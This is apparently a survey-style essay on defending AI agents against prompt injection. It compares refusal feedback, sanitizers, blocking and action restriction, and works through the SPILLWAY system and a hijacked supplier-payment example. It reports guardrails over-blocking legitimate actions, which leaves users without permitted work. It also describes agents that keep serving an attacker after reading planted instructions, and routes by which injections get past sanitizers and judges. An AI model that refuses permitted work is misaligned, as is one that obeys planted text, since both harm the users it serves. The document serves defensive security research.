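Agents respond somewhat better to a refusal that explains what went wrong. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The agents ran on five small and medium-sized Qwen models and handled customer-service tasks with no attacker. After a bare refusal, they often tried the same call again. With the fuller message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of refused actions that the agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48.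 Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

Even the better figure means agents recovered only 9% of the refused actions. Many of those actions were forbidden, so no wording would have helped. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents the same kind of feedback but no way to get permission to change anything, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

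Feedback seems to matter more when an attack has contaminated a legitimate task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guardrail with three verdicts: proceed, refuse, or update, which tells the agent what is wrong with its plan and has it try again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and instructions planted in tool outputs, attacks succeeded in 6.1% of cases and the agent completed 81.3% of the users' tasks. With ToolSafe, an earlier guardrail that only gives a general hint to try something safer, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases but the agent completed just 10.2% of the tasks. Returning a message wasn't enough by itself, since task completion rose only to 13.2% when Sun and colleagues put ToolSafe's guardrail model into their own system.

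A guardrail that keeps blocking legitimate actions can undo all this. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents against manipulative conversations. One guardrail in the test blocked something in 2.6% of harmless conversations, and 91.7% of all the conversations it interrupted still ended safely. Another blocked something in 24.7% of harmless conversations, and only 64.6% of all the conversations it interrupted ended safely. In 101 harmless conversations, this second guardrail never approved an action the user was entitled to, and 100 of those conversations failed. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a way to end such deadlocks, in which the guardrail permanently blocks the action after a set number of retries and sends the full history to a person.

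These studies suggest that a refusal should identify the rule, any way to satisfy it, and when the agent should stop and ask. Fixed wording is preferable because a model that has just read the attacker's text could repeat some of it in its explanation.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns blocked actions, after which the agent still has the information it has read. An agent that never receives the supplier's email can't find the delivery date by trying harder. The most useful notice would tell the agent that the guardrail withheld a message from the supplier, so it can ask the owner to look. Anthropic's system passes on suspicious tool outputs instead of blocking them, and adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

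### Which of these costs rewriting shares

Sanitizers also make false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies to them. On one reading of its SEP results, CommandSans left 82% of harmless texts unchanged. At that rate, only about 2% of tasks with 20 harmless outputs would have every output left unchanged ($0.82^{20} \approx 0.02$). The agents in Das and colleagues' AgentDojo test still finished most of their tasks, because an edit usually removes something the task didn't need. A sanitizer can therefore work with a far higher false-alarm rate than a detector that ends the task, though perhaps not a higher rate than a detector that lets the agent retry.

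How much an attacker can delay a sanitizer depends on its design. The small encoder in CommandSans does a fixed amount of work for each stretch of text, so planted text can't make it reason for longer. DataFilter and the Sanitizer from Bhagwatkar and colleagues write their output word by word, and an early DataFilter sometimes repeated itself endlessly even without an attack. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack only on guardrails that give verdicts, and no one seems to have published a test of it on a sanitizer. A developer who set a time limit on a sanitizer would face the same choice between passing on the raw text and withholding it.

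A sanitizer that falls back on blocking, as SIC does, also has the drawbacks of blocking. One that instead removes text without marking the removal gives the agent no message to act on.

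## Whether to rewrite, block or restrict the agent's actions

Rewriting and blocking both depend on a program that recognises attacks, and determined researchers have got past most of the programs they tested. A developer can instead assume that some attacks will get through and limit what the agent can do after reading them. Researchers disagree about which of these defences an agent's security should depend on, though most would use more than one.

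### The case for rewriting

Das and colleagues sum up their position as "Don't Block – Sanitize": a filter that removes every instruction to an AI doesn't have to judge which are malicious, and the agent can continue. They also object to systems that tightly restrict an agent, because these are complicated to build and leave the agent less capable. They report that an early one, CaMeL, securely completes 67% to 77% of tasks. (Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025.)

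Bhagwatkar and colleagues compare CaMeL with their own Sanitizer on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed about 54% of tasks with or without an attack, while the Sanitizer completed 74% without one and 69% with one. No standard attack succeeded against either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its developers' figures. CaMeL's security result is more solid because it relies on rules about where data may go, which an attacker can't change by rewording an injection. Stronger attacks succeeded against the Sanitizer in 30% of Slack cases.

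I find a different argument for rewriting more persuasive. An agent that has read a planted instruction may keep working for the attacker even if other software blocks everything it tries. Agents defended by ROPE did this when Lim and colleagues attacked them with forged messages. Limiting an agent's actions prevents the theft, but the user's work still doesn't get done.

### The case for blocking

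Nobody seems to have argued at length that agents should block first. The clearest advocate is Mike West, who argued in the browser debate that Chrome should refuse a suspicious page instead of removing scripts from it.

The best argument against rewriting content for agents is that a planted instruction is a reason to distrust whoever wrote the page. If an invoice contains a hidden command, its bank account number shouldn't be trusted either, but a sanitizer passes on the number in text that now looks clean. In tests, rewriting did little against retrieved passages that contained false information, and CommandSans left malicious code in place after removing the instructions around it.

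*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also recommends that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from four other countries wrote the guidance.

The strength of this argument depends on who wrote the rest of the content. An email from an unknown sender usually has one author, so one planted command discredits all of it. But if a page has 200 customer reviews, blocking it lets any one reviewer hide the other 199 by planting a command. The hacked supplier's email is a harder case, because the supplier wrote most of it and the intruder added one sentence. The owner needs to know both the delivery date and that someone has broken in.

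A developer can use the same detection method to raise an alert or to rewrite the input. IntentGuard, the defence in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025), lists the instructions a model intends to follow and compares each one with passages of the input to find where it came from. If an instruction came from untrusted text, IntentGuard either raises an alert or masks the suspicious passage and runs the model again. A company could use alerts when an agent makes payments and masking when it writes summaries.

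### The case for limiting actions first

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and so prioritizes limits enforced by ordinary code over keeping malicious text away from the model. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could.

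OWASP (2026), a security community known for its lists of common software risks, now ranks excessive agency third among the risks of language-model applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing controls on what it can access and do. OWASP's separate list for agents includes a principle of "least agency", which means granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) identifies the decisive factor as the authority an agent retains after an attacker has redirected it, but reports that its sources contain no measured result for the full set of layers it recommends.

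None of this guidance rejects filters. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend sanitizing all inputs to an agent, but expect this to only partly reduce many common risks. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed controls with defences that use a model's judgement.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn the idea into a strict requirement. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build such an agent:

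| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something restricted, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
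| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads that text without tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and models without tools | Change the content the program handles |
| Context-minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query |

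Suppose the furniture buyer's agent has a fixed plan to read the supplier's email and report to the owner. It can't forward invoices, whatever the email contains, but the planted text could still make it report the wrong delivery date. A fixed plan also fails if the owner asks the agent to deal with whatever the supplier needs, because the right action then depends on the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific applications.

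Some of their designs also rewrite content, though much more drastically than CommandSans. In one, a model without tools converts outside documentation into a formal description of the software's functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name, and the coding agent sees this description instead of the documentation. That leaves very little room for an instruction, but the agent loses all the explanations and examples. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer worked on both this paper and CommandSans, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

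CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern. A model writes a program from the user's request, and a special interpreter runs it, tracking where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether its rules allow the call to use that data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that simply allows email, where an injection could still send out private data in a plausible message. It also notes that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that the language's flexibility makes it hard to tell before a program runs where its data can flow.

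In current systems, strict limits reduce the number of tasks agents complete, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Such limits are also rare in practice. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern when the article appeared.

### A payment under SPILLWAY

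Lim and colleagues' system, SPILLWAY, combines a sanitizer, a fixed check on where actions can go, and a language-model judge that can reverse some of the check's refusals.

The check relies on the structure of tool outputs. An email tool usually returns the sender's address in a separate field, while an injection is normally in free text such as the body. SPILLWAY therefore builds an index of addresses, accounts and similar values from fields that the tool's developer has declared to hold them. It builds the index before the sanitizer edits anything, and only from the outputs of read-only tools. It excludes the results of any lookup the agent makes using a value that came only from tool output.

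Let $T$ be the user's request, $U$ the tool output so far, $I$ the index, and $F$ the free text in the tool output. When the agent proposes an action, the check looks at every target value $x$ that appears in $U$ but not in $T$. It admits the action directly if each of these values satisfies

$$x \in I \quad \text{and} \quad x \notin F$$

Values the user named don't need to meet this condition. Other rules, which Lim and colleagues call delegation rules, cover targets the user described indirectly, such as a contact detail of a person named in the request. The check also blocks targets that appear in neither the request nor any tool output, which stops the agent from using an invented address.

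Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The email's body gives the supplier's account number, but an intruder has added a notice that the account has changed, with a new number. SPILLWAY's published rules would handle the payment like this:

1. The email tool returns the message as a record, and SPILLWAY adds the sender's address to the index. Both account numbers are in the body, so neither enters the index.
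2. The sanitizer recognises the claim that an account has changed. It replaces the claim and the new number with a placeholder, and stores the removed text outside the agent's context.
3. The agent reads the rest and proposes paying the supplier's usual account. The check refuses at first, because the number is in free text and the owner didn't give it.
4. If no delegation rule covers the account, the judge considers the payment. It decides whether the owner's task implies this recipient, and separately whether the owner asked for this action and content. The payment goes through only if both answers are yes, and a missing answer counts as no.
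5. If the agent instead proposes paying the intruder's account, the check refuses, and SPILLWAY doesn't consult the judge because the number is in the removed text. The agent receives a message asking it to try again with values from the owner's request.

The last step protects the judge from a convincing story only if the sanitizer removed the number. If the intruder had replaced the number on the invoice without mentioning the change, no rule about changed accounts would have matched, and the judge would have decided whether to allow the payment. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's target can still get through the judge or a delegation rule.

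SPILLWAY blocks some actions regardless of the judge's verdict. It stops the agent from giving a new person access to a workspace if that person is named only in tool output. When the user asks for the cheapest or largest item, SPILLWAY checks the tool's own listing and blocks irreversible actions on any other item.

### What each part of SPILLWAY contributes

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models in AgentDojo's four settings. The standard attack never redirected an action to an attacker's target in 2,847 cases. If the cases were independent and the true success rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ cases would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound of

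$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about 0.1% for all 2,847 cases, but 2.8% for the smallest group, which had 105. It applies only to this attack, and a better one could do much more damage.

On average, agents with SPILLWAY completed 52% of tasks without an attack, compared with 54% for undefended agents. Under attack, they completed 47%, compared with 42%. But on Slack tasks, SPILLWAY lowered the completion rate both without an attack, from 68% to 57%, and with one, from 47% to 42%. SPILLWAY did best on office and travel tasks under attack.

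To find out what each part does, Lim and colleagues ran the check alone and then added the other parts, using the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3:

| Parts in use | Attacker's targets that got through | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check | None | 18% on Slack, 24% on travel |
| Check and judge | An attacker's bank account, and an attacker's address as a meeting participant | 24% on travel, and 4 percentage points more on banking than with the check alone |
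| Check and sanitizer | None | 29% on Slack, 34% on travel |
| All three | None | 29% on Slack, 34% on travel |

The check had already reduced attack success to zero, so the sanitizer's benefit was that agents which never read the injection did more of the user's work. The judge contributed little to the final system. Averaged over the four settings, agents completed 35% of tasks with the check and sanitizer, and 36% with all three parts. The full system came from a later build, so even that small difference may have another cause. Lim and colleagues didn't report a run with the sanitizer alone, so it's unclear how many attacks it would have stopped.

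When Lim and colleagues replayed *PISmith*'s attacks, 0.6% succeeded against SPILLWAY, whose agent completed 26% of tasks. DRIFT, which checks each tool call against a plan, completed 43% of tasks but let 6.4% of attacks through. A company that handles payments would probably prefer SPILLWAY's result, while one whose agent only sorts restaurant bookings might not.

### Where SPILLWAY's protection ends

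Some of the sanitizer's rules match the exact wrapper that AgentDojo's standard attack puts around its injections, so the gains in completed tasks under that attack may be larger than a company would see against injections worded differently. Wording matters less for the check, because rewording an email doesn't move an attacker's address into a trusted field.

Lim and colleagues also added rules about addresses and about changed accounts after seeing some attacks succeed. The success rate of *AutoDojo*'s optimised attacks then fell from between 0.7% and 1.4%, depending on the setting, to zero.

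SPILLWAY's main guarantee covers where an action goes but not what it says. An injection could put false figures in a report that the agent sends to the right person, or change the delivery date in a summary. The guarantee also assumes that attackers write only free text, but anyone who sends an email from their own account also controls the sender field. Lim and colleagues tested that case with 126 attacks, and only one worked on an undefended agent. SPILLWAY stopped it, but a single working attack is a weak test. In the same test, the full system completed 55% of tasks and the check alone completed 61%, so the sanitizer may have done more harm than good here.

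For every new tool, a developer also has to declare which fields identify people, accounts or files, and which actions can cause harm. A wrong declaration could let an attacker's value into the index.

### Building a sanitizer that does less harm

A developer who rewrites content should edit a copy, as Cheng and colleagues' CodeSentinel does, and make sure the agent doesn't save that copy over the original. SPILLWAY applies the same principle by building its index from the unedited record.

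The sanitizer should mark each cut in fixed wording that can't repeat the injection. SPILLWAY marks cuts with a placeholder, and Internet Explorer 8 showed the visitor a notice. The user may also need to know about an attempted attack.

Sanitization should come after the last conversion, just as Bates and colleagues put their browser filter after the HTML parser. They warned that even a careful imitation of the parser would probably differ from it in small ways that attackers could exploit. For an agent, this means sanitizing the exact text that will enter the model's context, after software has decoded it, converted it from HTML and shortened it.

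The sanitizer should also have no authority to act. SPILLWAY's sanitizer can't add a target to the index or approve an action, and removing text can only reduce what the judge may approve. The model in CommandSans can't carry out instructions. An attacker who fools such a sanitizer can still damage the text or get an injection through, but can't use the sanitizer to take actions such as sending an email.

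Developers need a record of what the sanitizer removed so they can correct its mistakes and spot attacks. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend logging by default and denying agents write access to the logs. The record is dangerous for another agent to read because it consists largely of injections. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists log entries among the places where attackers can plant instructions.

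Finally, developers should test whether the sanitizer harms clean content. Klein and Johns could tell that HTML sanitizers had activated otherwise harmless scripts only because they also ran each fragment without a sanitizer. To make the same comparison for an agent, developers would run ordinary tasks with no attack, with and without the sanitizer, several times each. When Lim and colleagues repeated identical runs of an early version of SPILLWAY, the share of tasks completed in a setting had a standard deviation of up to 4.1 percentage points, so a single run could easily hide a small loss or suggest one that isn't there.

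### Which act suits which agent

No published study compares rewriting, blocking and restricting across different kinds of work, so these choices are judgements based on the separate results.

| Situation | Suitable act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent summarises strangers' text for a person and can't send, pay or delete anything | Rewrite by deleting, and mark the cuts | A missed injection can distort the summary but can't trigger an action |
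| The agent reads strangers' text and can send data or money | Restrict where its actions can go, then rewrite | In the tests by Lim and colleagues, the check stopped the attacks and the sanitizer helped the agent finish its work |
| The user's request already determines every step | Restrict the agent to a plan made before it reads anything | An injection can't add a step, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain |
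| The task needs only a date, a number or an address | Rewrite by extracting that value in a strict format | The format leaves little room for an instruction, though the value may be false |
| Many strangers write on one page, such as a page of reviews | Rewrite, or process each contribution separately | Blocking would let one contributor hide all the others |
| An unknown sender's message contains a planted command, and the task can proceed without the message | Block it and tell the user | The same person probably wrote the rest |
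| A payment depends on an account number in an email | Restrict: hold the payment until a person confirms the number by another route | A filter can't tell a false number from a true one |
| The agent edits and saves source code | Pass the files unchanged, and restrict what the agent can run or publish | Edits can break working code or end up in the saved files |
| A guardrail runs out of time or can't reach a verdict on a risky action | Block the action and ask a person | ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend stopping when uncertain |
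| The owner couldn't tolerate even one successful attack | Don't give the task to an agent | David C expects some risk to remain whatever the design |
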